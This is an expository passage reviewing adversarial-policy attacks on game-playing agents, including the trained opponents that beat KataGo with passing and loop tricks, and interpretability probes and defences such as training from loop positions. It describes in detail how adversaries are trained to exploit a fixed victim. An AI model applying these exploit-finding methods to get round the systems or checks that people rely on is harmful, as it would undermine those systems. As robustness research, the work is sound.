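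Odd behaviour alone did not have this effect in this game or in sumo wrestling. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time in both. In a football penalty game, such opponents won as often as 30–50% of the time, so some of the victims there coped badly with unusual opponents in general.

In sumo between two-legged robots, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. Some of the victims' defeats may be due to a rule change. Gleave and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a loss, but the original game, on which the victims had presumably trained, counted it as a draw.

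The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. Each adversary's training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers kept the best of five training runs against each victim. That exaggerates how well a typical run does, but it works for finding a lower bound, because one winning opponent is enough.

If the runner and its normal blocker had reached an equilibrium in self-play, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of the time. The adversary won 86%, so they were far from equilibrium. But these robots were clumsy and didn't use search, and in 2019 it was reasonable to expect a superhuman board-game program to be harder to exploit.

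### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted the method to Go by changing AlphaZero's training loop. In their version, which they call *victim-play*, the adversary plays its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is to move, because the aim is to exploit KataGo's moves rather than imitate them.

The search must also change, because AlphaZero's search models the opponent as playing the way the program does. *Adversarial tree search* instead takes the victim's replies from the victim's network and chooses the adversary's moves by the usual selection rule.

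Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a trap has two possible replies. The correct reply leaves the adversary with a 5% chance of winning, and the wrong one gives it 95%. A search that expects the correct reply values the trap at about 0.05 and gives it few visits. If KataGo's network plays the wrong reply 90% of the time, the adversarial search values it at

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86 ,$$

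and returns to it again and again.

The standard version of the adversary's search samples replies directly from KataGo's policy, so it models a KataGo that does not search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's search inside the adversary's, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits simulated for each reply. Wang and colleagues tested it on five positions from games in which the adversary had a winning position against KataGo at a million visits but lost. The standard search chose a losing move in all five. Simulating 10 visits for each KataGo reply corrected two of these moves, and simulating 100,000 corrected all five. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help and may have hurt.

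The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. Gleave and colleagues had assumed even less access, because their adversaries saw only the victim's actions.

Without KataGo's weights, the adversary had to start from random ones. Wang and colleagues also preferred this because an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo might have just become a better Go player. But a random player loses almost every game to KataGo, and an agent that always loses learns little from the results. KataGo's training method helps slightly because it also trains networks to predict details that vary even among lost games, such as who will own each point on the board.

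The main solution was to raise the victim's strength in stages. For the loop attack, the adversary first faced a weak network from early in KataGo's training, then ten successively later ones, all without search. It moved on whenever it won more than half of its games. It then faced the strongest network with 2 visits, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. In these stages it had to win 75% of its games to advance.

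Wang and colleagues found that evaluating a position with the adversary's small network took about 1/48 as much computation as with the strongest KataGo network.

### The passing attack and its scoring rule

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. Using 600 search visits per move, it won 99.9% of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Even without search, KataGo plays at roughly the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

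Much cruder attacks also had some success. A script that played random legal moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a script that played random moves anywhere. These scripts worked poorly once KataGo had even 4 visits, and their wins against the strongest network mostly depended on the points White receives for moving second. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

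Lan and colleagues' objection to the scoring has some merit. The rules in these tests counted most dead stones as alive, so KataGo could lose all the points for a territory that contained a few hopeless opposing stones. Under the scoring convention humans use, KataGo was winning easily when it passed.

But KataGo was configured to play by rules that differ from the human convention. It trained under many rule sets, receives the current one as an input, and has optional settings for playing people, which Wang and colleagues had turned off. They describe the rules in their tests as at least as common in its training as any other set. KataGo's developer estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of its training, or perhaps 10–20% if one ignores differences between rule sets that don't matter here. So KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was given. The attack is still limited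 evidence about KataGo's judgement of Go as people play it, because a human opponent would have agreed that the stones were dead.

Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a simple rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory it could not lose even by passing on every turn. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule made little difference to KataGo's strength, and the restricted version won 46% of its games against the original.

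However, the rule created a new weakness. In a *seki*, two groups share their last liberties, and whichever player moves there first loses stones. Both players should leave the area alone and pass when no other moves remain. The restricted KataGo had to play there instead of passing. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. It beat the restricted KataGo consistently but lost to the original.

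### The loop attack

Wang and colleagues trained the loop adversary against the restricted KataGo so that it could not win by the passing trick. The adversary won all 1,048 games against this version when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than any human. Removing the restriction made little difference, as the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at the same number of visits.

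This attack does not depend on how the players count dead stones, because the adversary captures the ring and the stones leave the board.

It took far more compute to train than the passing attack. The table shows how the win rate against the restricted KataGo at 4,096 visits rose with training. The middle column gives the compute used as a share of KataGo's own training compute.

| Adversary's training, in GPU-days | Share of KataGo's | Games won |
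|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The researchers' estimate of KataGo's computation is a lower bound, so the true shares may be smaller. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo, but each game took more computation because KataGo searched so much towards the end of the adversary's training.

The adversary can play on boards of 7×7 or larger, but it beat KataGo at 8,192 visits only on boards of 12×12 or larger. It builds its loops on those same sizes.

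### Why losing to amateurs matters

By the usual Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo, and so the strongest Go player in the world. If the adversary had simply learned to play Go better than KataGo with less training, the result would be impressive but would not show a particular weakness in KataGo.

A team member who was a novice at Go beat the loop adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary overwhelmingly. Wang and colleagues put the loop adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ended with a rating of around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

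The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. A single scale of strength cannot explain these results, so the adversary's wins must come from something specific to KataGo, or to programs like it.

The adversary's search predicted human opponents' replies with KataGo's network, which may have handicapped it against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much. Even if it had, the conclusion would stand, because an opponent that needs to know exactly how its victim will reply is exploiting that victim.

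The adversary was specialised to particular versions of KataGo. The final adversary did poorly against the weak early network it had faced at the start of its training. The passing adversary once beat an older KataGo network in over 90% of games, but its win rate against that network fell to about 22% as it kept training against the newest one.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues ran the loop adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still simulated KataGo, so it must have mispredicted many of these programs' replies.

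Win rates this low give no useful bound on either program's exploitability. They are still surprising, because a player with a beginner's rating should practically never beat programs that even the best professionals almost never beat.

The human results are much stronger evidence that the weakness is widespread. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot set up by someone outside the team, which was then the strongest bot available on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero also lost to Pelrine when playing with 100,000 visits each.

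Pelrine trapped rings as the adversary did, and held enough of the rest of the board that each capture decided the game. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones.

A memorised sequence of moves would not have worked against so many programs, and Pelrine had no access to their networks' outputs. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before a trained opponent found it. A strong player could then copy the attack.

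### Learning an approximate best response

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method that is not limited to Go. Poker researchers had long measured how a program would do against its worst-case opponent, but exact calculation is infeasible in large games, and the existing approximations relied on knowledge of poker. The algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines tree search with reinforcement learning to approximate the best response to a fixed agent. The researchers tested it in several games against agents that included versions of AlphaZero.

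Like the attacks on KataGo, this adversary uses the victim's policy inside its search and trains against a victim that uses progressively more search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% against the same program with 800 simulations. By the formula above, AlphaZero's exploitability is at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with 800 simulations. This adversary gained less against AlphaZero with search, but that doesn't mean search makes AlphaZero much safer.

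The strength of that AlphaZero is less clear because it had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through three chains of other programs and players. The estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly better than any human. Wang and colleagues' result against KataGo is therefore better evidence about superhuman programs, while Timbers and colleagues offer more evidence that the method works in more than one game.

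### Searching for bad starting situations

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method that looks for failures by varying the starting situation rather than by training an opponent. The paper tests it on TiZero, an agent that learned simulated 11-a-side football through self-play, hand-designed stages of increasing difficulty and extra rewards for useful behaviour.

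MADRID keeps an archive of starting situations, sorted by the position of the ball and by a *reference policy*, another existing player that serves as a comparison. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes an archive that divides the pitch into 160 areas. The method repeats these steps:

1. Select a situation from the archive.
2. Change it slightly.
3. Estimate the victim's *regret*, which is how much worse it does from there than the reference policy.
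4. Put the new situation in the archive if its regret is higher than that of the one already stored for that area and reference policy.

The division into areas keeps the search from filling the archive with copies of the same mistake. The failures Samvelyan reports include situations where TiZero makes mistakes involving the offside rule.

Regret distinguishes mistakes from hopeless positions, which a plain count of goals would not. A team may concede from a hopeless position without making a mistake, but if the reference policy does better from exactly the same start, TiZero could have done better too.

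The same comparison misses weaknesses that the agent shares with all the reference policies. If they all concede from a situation that a perfect team would win, the regret is zero and MADRID discards the situation. One of the reference policies is a version of TiZero, and two versions of one agent may well share a weakness. MADRID can also discard a serious failure if an even worse one occurs with the ball in the same area.

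MADRID is a poor way to find traps that an opponent has to carry out deliberately. Starting KataGo from a half-finished ring would reveal little if its opponent didn't know how to continue the attack. Also, because the search places the players directly, some of its situations may never arise from a normal kick-off. The victim's failure in such a situation would still be a mistake, but an opponent might not be able to bring it about.

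### When the search finds nothing

A trained opponent has none of those problems, but it is also a reinforcement-learning agent and can overlook moves for the same reasons as its victim. If an exploit pays off only after a long series of unlikely moves, the opponent may never complete it and so never learn that it works.

An adversary may also settle on the first weakness it finds. KataGo misjudged loops all along, but the first adversary found the passing trick, and training then gave it no incentive to search further. The loop attack appeared only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the trick. The seki attack came from a run with different starting weights, and the gift attack came from later work by Tseng and colleagues.

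A program that beats one adversary in every test game may still lose to another. The passing adversary later lost all 1,000 games against the restricted KataGo. If its true win rate is $w$, the chance of losing every game is $(1-w)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% once $w$ exceeds about 0.3%. A tester could therefore be confident that this adversary would hardly ever beat the restricted program. Yet the loop adversary beat the same program, without search, in every game. Exploitability depends on the best of all possible opponents, so a precise estimate of one opponent's win rate is not enough to establish it.

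Researchers can also stop training an adversary before it finds a failure. In training, the loop adversary lost to KataGo at 4,096 visits for a long time before its win rate rose sharply. A team with a smaller budget might have given up and reported that KataGo's search had made it safe. There was an earlier sign of progress in the scores, as the adversary had been losing by gradually smaller margins before it began to win.

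## Checking what the network represents

Losses to a trained opponent can prove that KataGo misjudges rings of stones, but they don't show what goes wrong inside the network. The same blunder could occur because the network never represents that a ring is in danger, or because it represents the danger in one layer but doesn't use that information when it outputs a move.

Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called *activations*. Researchers can try to read a feature of the position from the activations. They can also change the activations and check whether the agent chooses a different move.

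### Reading a feature with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts a feature from the activations. The researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations $z$ of one layer, and labels each position with the feature's true value $c$, such as the difference in the number of pawns. The probe's prediction is

$$\hat c=w\cdot z+b ,$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make these predictions most accurate. The agent's network stays fixed throughout. The researcher then tests the probe on new positions.

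A high score is not enough, because the position on the board already determines every such feature. A powerful probe could work out the feature from activations that merely listed the pieces. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and compare its score with a control:

- McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained the same kind of probe on the network's raw input, to measure what the layers had added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, which have no connection to the position.
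- Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their control moved every cell to another place, in the same way on each board. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex.
- In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

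Suppose a probe recognises a Hex pattern on 90% of real boards and 65% of shuffled ones. Only the difference of 25 percentage points is evidence about what the network has learned.

### Chess features in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained probes for the terms in an older Stockfish evaluation function and for 116 other features, such as pins and forks. They repeated this for every layer of AlphaZero's network and many stages of its training, using positions from human games. For features with a range of values, they scored the probes by

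$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum(c-\hat c)^2}{\sum(c-\bar c)^2},$$

where $\bar c$ is the feature's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The probes predicted Stockfish's overall score well, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer of the trained network. They also accurately predicted whether a queen was open to capture and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. Accuracy on the checkmate threat kept rising through the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without search.

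Other features were hard to predict, especially those about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. A few features had scores near zero in every layer.

Low scores don't prove that the network lacks these features. McGrath and colleagues penalised probes for using many activations, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so the information may have been spread across too many activations for the probes to capture. In their hypothetical example, the network marks the square of any queen that can be captured. The penalty could leave a probe with weights only on the squares where this happens most often, so it would miss a threatened queen on an unusual square even though the network had marked it.

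Some features, such as the difference in piece counts, were easy to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones. The network may use such a feature to calculate something else and then discard it, or it may store the feature in a form that a linear probe can't read. Researchers who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never computed it.

A probe's errors can also reveal differences between programs. Among the most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's score were 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, Black's queen could be captured. AlphaZero's network has to account for such a capture in its evaluation, whereas Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to, because its search continues through exchanges of pieces. The errors therefore came partly from this difference, not from a missing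 feature.

An accurate probe may still be detecting something that only correlates with the feature. In ordinary games of Go, a large group with many liberties is usually safe, so a probe for liberties might detect the network's estimate of safety instead. A ring-shaped group can have many liberties and still be in danger, but such positions are so rare that researchers would have to score the probe on them separately to notice the difference.

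### Changing the activations

A network can contain a feature that has no influence on its moves, so Lovering and colleagues also tested whether their Hex agent could use each pattern to win. By the end of training, it could do so for every pattern that helps a player connect, and probes could also detect those patterns in the network. But the researchers did not test whether the information the probes found produced the winning moves.

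Changing the board doesn't settle what the network represents either, because one edit can alter many features. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen is pinned to its king, so moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

Researchers can instead change the activations directly. A common method, *activation patching*, uses two positions that differ in one important detail:

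1. Run the network on both positions and record its activations.
2. Run it on the first position again, but replace some activations with those from the second.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the second position.

If replacing the activations changes the output a lot, the network uses information they carry about the detail. If the output stays the same, the network may still use another copy of that information elsewhere. The replacement can also create a combination of activations that no real position would produce, and that alone may make the network behave oddly.

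### How Leela Zero reads ladders

The article about Leela Zero's network that drew Wu's comments on liberties used this method to study *ladders*. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group, and the other keeps extending it by one stone to escape. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the group at the edge unless it first reaches a *ladder breaker*, such as a friendly stone in its path.

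According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs can misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo's developers fixed this by adding separate code that reads ladders and passes the answer to the network. Leela Zero has no such input, so its network has to judge ladders from the stones.

The experiment used 50 pairs of positions with and without a breaker. Without one, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical prior of 39.7%. With one, the prior fell to 3.4%. If $p_0$ is the prior without a breaker, $p_1$ the prior with one, and $p$ the prior after patching, the size of the effect is

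$$\frac{\log p-\log p_0}{\log p_1-\log p_0}.$$

This is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it accounts for the whole difference.

Leela Zero's network has 40 layers, each with 256 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. An effect of 79.9% lowers the typical prior of 39.7% to about 5.6%.

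This judgement also appears in the network about as early as the architecture allows. Each layer contains two convolutions, so information can travel at most two points per layer. In one example, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the point where the attacker would play, and channel 118 differed sharply between the two positions by the fourth layer.

Channel 118 does not detect ladders, however. When the author removed the ladder by moving a stone, the network's priors changed completely, but the channel looked nearly the same. It seems to record whether a stone lies in a certain diagonal direction, and other layers must determine whether that matters. It covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the network appears to have a similar channel for each of the others.

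The author found the channel where the network stores its answer, but had less success tracing how the network computes it. A set of 154 channels from the first four layers accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect.

The positions also covered ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. The author suggests that long ladders are rare in training because players seldom play them out. Channel 118 has a large effect on the ladders the network handles well, but this doesn't show what goes wrong on the others.

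Studying the network's internals also helped the author predict a fault in its play. The weights showed that the network stores information about passing along the top edge of its grids, and that activations in the third row from the bottom also slightly raise the prior for a pass. The author therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass when a position's best moves were in that row than when the same position was rotated. The prior for passing was two to three times as high, although rotating a Go board should not affect it.

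### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching to a Leela Chess Zero network that had 15 transformer layers and ran without search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. This favoured changes to details that matter only to a player who looks ahead.

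In each solution, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers patched one square at a time and measured the change in the *log odds* of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%.

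They compared this with the other squares, leaving out the one they had edited and the one where the first move lands. Even the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues then found part of the route this information takes. A transformer layer has several attention heads, and each uses a 64×64 table of weights to pass information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often passed information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. Setting the single weight connecting these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights in the same table had a much smaller effect.

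A probe also correctly predicted the landing square of the player's second move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on the network with random weights. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

Jenner and colleagues studied only difficult puzzles that the network solves. They left out the failures because the network might be considering many different wrong lines, and they wouldn't have known which one to look for. Their results therefore don't show whether, in the puzzles it gets wrong, the network fails to find the right line or finds it and then rejects it.

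Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, offer some evidence that the same network can reject a correct move. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and recorded the move it then ranked highest. The network generally played better when they kept more layers. In a tournament between these versions, the rating rose from 614 after the first layer to 1,361 after the thirteenth and 2,264 for the full network.

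But the network's preferred move in a puzzle often changed back and forth from layer to layer. Sometimes early layers gave the correct move and later layers replaced it with a wrong one, and the full network failed some puzzles that a middle layer had solved.

An intermediate layer may sometimes produce the right move by luck. If each of 15 layers had an independent 5% chance of doing so, at least one would produce the right move in 54% of puzzles. Real layers build on one another, so their outputs are not independent, but a correct move at an intermediate layer still doesn't prove that the network represented the reason it was correct. Researchers could test this by patching the layers that dropped the move and checking whether it returned.

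### A one-stone change to a ring

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in nearly identical pairs of Go positions, with a ring closed in one position and broken in the other. They made one pair by changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

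The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, not just near the stone. The same channels stood out in a simple hand-built position. They also differed, but less strongly, in a position where the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

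The researchers also gave the closed ring to a later version of KataGo, which had trained on some games that started from ring positions. Its activations differed from the older network's in the same channels, and the change resembled the effect of breaking the ring. To check whether further training alone could explain this, they compared nine versions of the network. The two that had trained on rings differed from the older network much more than the others did.

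These results link the channels to the error, but don't show how the network makes it. The channels might record the network's prediction of the winner. If so, they would also change when closing the ring changed the evaluation, and would change less when the ring was safe anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the sign of the activations depended on whose turn it was, which would also fit this explanation.

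Wang and colleagues say that the layer-26 channels may not be the root cause of the error, because the differences between the older network and the versions trained on rings, averaged over each channel, became pronounced from about layer 21. They also did not patch the layer-26 channels, which would mean copying their activations from the broken ring into the closed one. If patching corrected KataGo's evaluation, it would show that the error passes through these channels, but not whether the network produced it by counting liberties twice, counting eyes twice or using some other faulty rule.

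### What the possible results support

Probes and interventions can give several combinations of results, and each has more than one explanation.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No probe can read the feature | The network does not compute it | The network stores it in a complex form, or the probe had too few examples |
| A probe can read it, but changing it has no effect | The network does not use it to choose the move | The network uses another copy, or the feature doesn't matter in the positions tested |
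| Changing it affects the move, but only in common positions | The network relies on a rule that does not extend to rare ones | The network stores the feature differently in rare positions, so the change misses it |

KataGo's trouble with rings might be closest to the third row. The network receives liberty counts as input, so it doesn't have to count them itself, yet it still misjudges rings. This makes it more likely that the problem is in how it uses those counts, or in a less literal quantity such as the number of moves needed to capture a group.

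KataGo is also a poor choice for testing the liberty-counting hypothesis, because its input includes liberty counts and a probe could simply read those. Researchers could use Leela Zero instead, or probe for eyes, as Wu recommends. If the network counts an eye again each time information travels round a ring, the probe's reading should keep rising from layer to layer in a closed ring and level off in a broken one. Changing the network's activations to lower the reading to the correct number should then make the network treat the ring as unsafe.

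Nobody appears to have published such a test on a Go network in 2025 or 2026. Recent studies with suitable methods have used chess instead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how much each attention head affects the network's move. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, the influential heads lie deeper in the network at higher skill levels.

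*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a network that imitates human chess players of different strengths. The paper uses *sparse autoencoders*, which learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. The researchers match some of these features to known properties of the board, then strengthen or weaken them to see how the network responds. A probe can find only a feature that somebody has already defined, but a sparse autoencoder might reveal an unexpected rule for judging rings, provided it was trained on enough positions that contain them.

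## Training and design changes that reduce the failures

Researchers can try to correct KataGo's play without knowing exactly which rule it misapplies to a ring of stones. They can change the games it trains on, the opponents it plays or the code around its network. To test a change fairly, they need to train a new adversary against the modified program.

### Starting games from loop positions

The most direct remedy is to start some self-play games in the situation that self-play rarely reaches. If a fraction $\beta$ of games begin from chosen positions and the rest begin as usual, the distribution of starting positions becomes

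$$d_{\text{start}}=(1-\beta)\,d_{\text{usual}}+\beta\,d_{\text{chosen}} .$$

KataGo's main training run has done this since December 2022. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of games ($\beta=0.0008$) initially started from hand-written positions based on the original loop attack. Go players online then found other loops that KataGo misjudged, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

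Even 0.08% is a large change for such a rare shape. If important loops arise in at most 0.1% of ordinary self-play games, as Wu estimates, the chosen positions increased the number of games with such a loop by at least 80%. The attack is also already under way in these positions, so both copies of KataGo have to deal with it.

KataGo soon began to beat the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a web page by the researchers behind the attack, reports that KataGo's May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, even without search. The researchers then trained the adversary further against this network. Tseng and colleagues later trained the resulting adversary separately against two newer networks.

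| KataGo network | Further training of the adversary, in GPU-days | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added positions from the December loop attack and the gift attack. Against the May 2024 network, the loop adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. But the new adversary found a larger, oblong ring that KataGo still misjudged.

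Each row of the table has a different adversary, so the rising win rates do not show that KataGo became worse at handling loops. Tseng and colleagues guess that the December adversary was weaker partly because it happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. That adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring. They also suspect that KataGo's training on loops had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, which would favour such a narrow attack.

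That attack was difficult for a person to copy. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network with it at 512 visits. In the failed attempts, KataGo responded to the danger in time. Pelrine eventually succeeded by disguising the decisive threat with a move that both threatened to cut off the ring's tail and filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo then had one more chance to save the ring, by capturing stones inside it, but did not take it.

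The larger ring was much easier to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

Starting games from loops corrects KataGo's judgement of the loops in those games and of similar ones, but not of every loop. The chess agent that Zahavy and colleagues trained from puzzle positions had the same limitation.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair leaves other weaknesses, a developer can keep looking for them and repairing them. Tseng and colleagues tried this with a KataGo network from June 2022, before the official training on loops began, and the original loop adversary. They repeated two steps for nine rounds:

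1. Train KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary further, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or its computing budget runs out.

This method doesn't need anyone to write down the positions where KataGo fails. The 18% share came from preliminary experiments on how much of the training data should come from games against the adversary. When such games supplied 20% or more of the data, KataGo's general play often became much weaker, and when they supplied 5% or less, it learned the defence more slowly. The researchers chose about 10%. Since KataGo learned only from its own moves in these games, each produced half as much data about moves as a self-play game, and

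$$\frac{0.18}{0.18+2\times0.82}\approx0.10 .$$

Each defence worked against the attack used to train it. At 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. It also remained strong against earlier ones, probably because its training data included games from all previous rounds. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that played badly apart from their one attack.

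The adversary trained after the ninth defence won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it, including all the earlier rounds, used 26% as much computation as training KataGo.

All the adversaries in these rounds exploited a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. One built a very large group inside the ring. Others built groups involving *kos*, in which the players could take turns recapturing a single stone. The last adversary mostly used a small diamond of stones. Tseng and colleagues say a human player who learned to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

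They also trained two more adversaries against the final version of KataGo, without using versions from earlier rounds. One won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. It also built a ring, but with an unusual weak point.

The ring included several *bamboo joints*, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other. The adversary surrounded the ring and then threatened to split one of these joints. KataGo connected it, a mistake an amateur would have avoided. The move used up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captured everything. KataGo could instead have captured one of several stones that the adversary had left in atari.

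The other adversary, which usually began by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The nine rounds made attacks harder at higher search settings. At 4,096 visits, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games, and further training brought little progress. The original adversary eventually won 97% against the undefended network at that setting. The two adversaries' failure doesn't prove that KataGo was safe with more search, because the adversary from the nine rounds, which had never trained against more than 512 visits, was still winning at 65,536.

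The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack on it took 1,195, although Tseng and colleagues think a better training schedule would have saved about 420 of those. These figures favour the defender only if somebody else finds the attacks, because a developer who wants to find them first needs the compute for both.

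The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final network lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, which corresponds to a deficit of about 115 Elo points. The games against adversaries may not be the only cause, because the researchers also trained with a single set of scoring rules and turned off several features of KataGo's normal self-play to simplify the work. KataGo's official run devotes a much smaller share of its games to loops, and its networks have kept getting stronger.

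### Randomised units in Dota 2

Each remedy so far has started from a known weakness. Developers can also make training more varied in general, to try to cover weaknesses nobody has found yet.

In March 2017, OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent could beat other bots but not people. OpenAI then began randomising the units' properties during training, including their health, speed and starting level, and the agent started to beat people. Later, one test player was consistently beating the one-against-one bot, but began to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation.

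The changes probably help because they make different choices worthwhile. If one copy of the agent is unusually fast, it may gain from a chase that would normally fail, and the other copy then gets practice at being chased. However, much of this practice takes place in states that real games cannot reach.

OpenAI Five used the same randomisation and also assigned each hero at random to some of the map's lanes at the start of each training game. It penalised heroes for leaving those lanes before a randomly chosen time. This made the agents play in places they might otherwise have avoided, without changing the units' abilities.

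OpenAI reports no win rates and no comparison with an agent trained for equally long without randomisation, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes. The bot that visitors beat in August 2017 had presumably trained with randomised speeds, but some still won by buying items that made them faster than the bot. Visitors also beat it by creep pulling, and changes to individual units would do little to make a copy of the bot carry out such a long plan during training.

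### Self-play from recorded games

Recorded games can supply situations that random changes would rarely produce. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start a fraction $\beta$ of self-play games from states in such records. KataGo's training uses the same mixture, but with this method nobody has to pick out the positions where the agent fails. The recorded players need enough skill to reach important situations, but they don't have to make good decisions once they get there.

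The researchers tested the method on Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. To make learning harder, they required players to take each action by walking across a grid to its square, with just enough steps to get there. A player who missed the square forfeited the game. An untrained agent with a 50% chance of making each step correctly would complete a 20-step walk about once in a million attempts. The underlying card games were still small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

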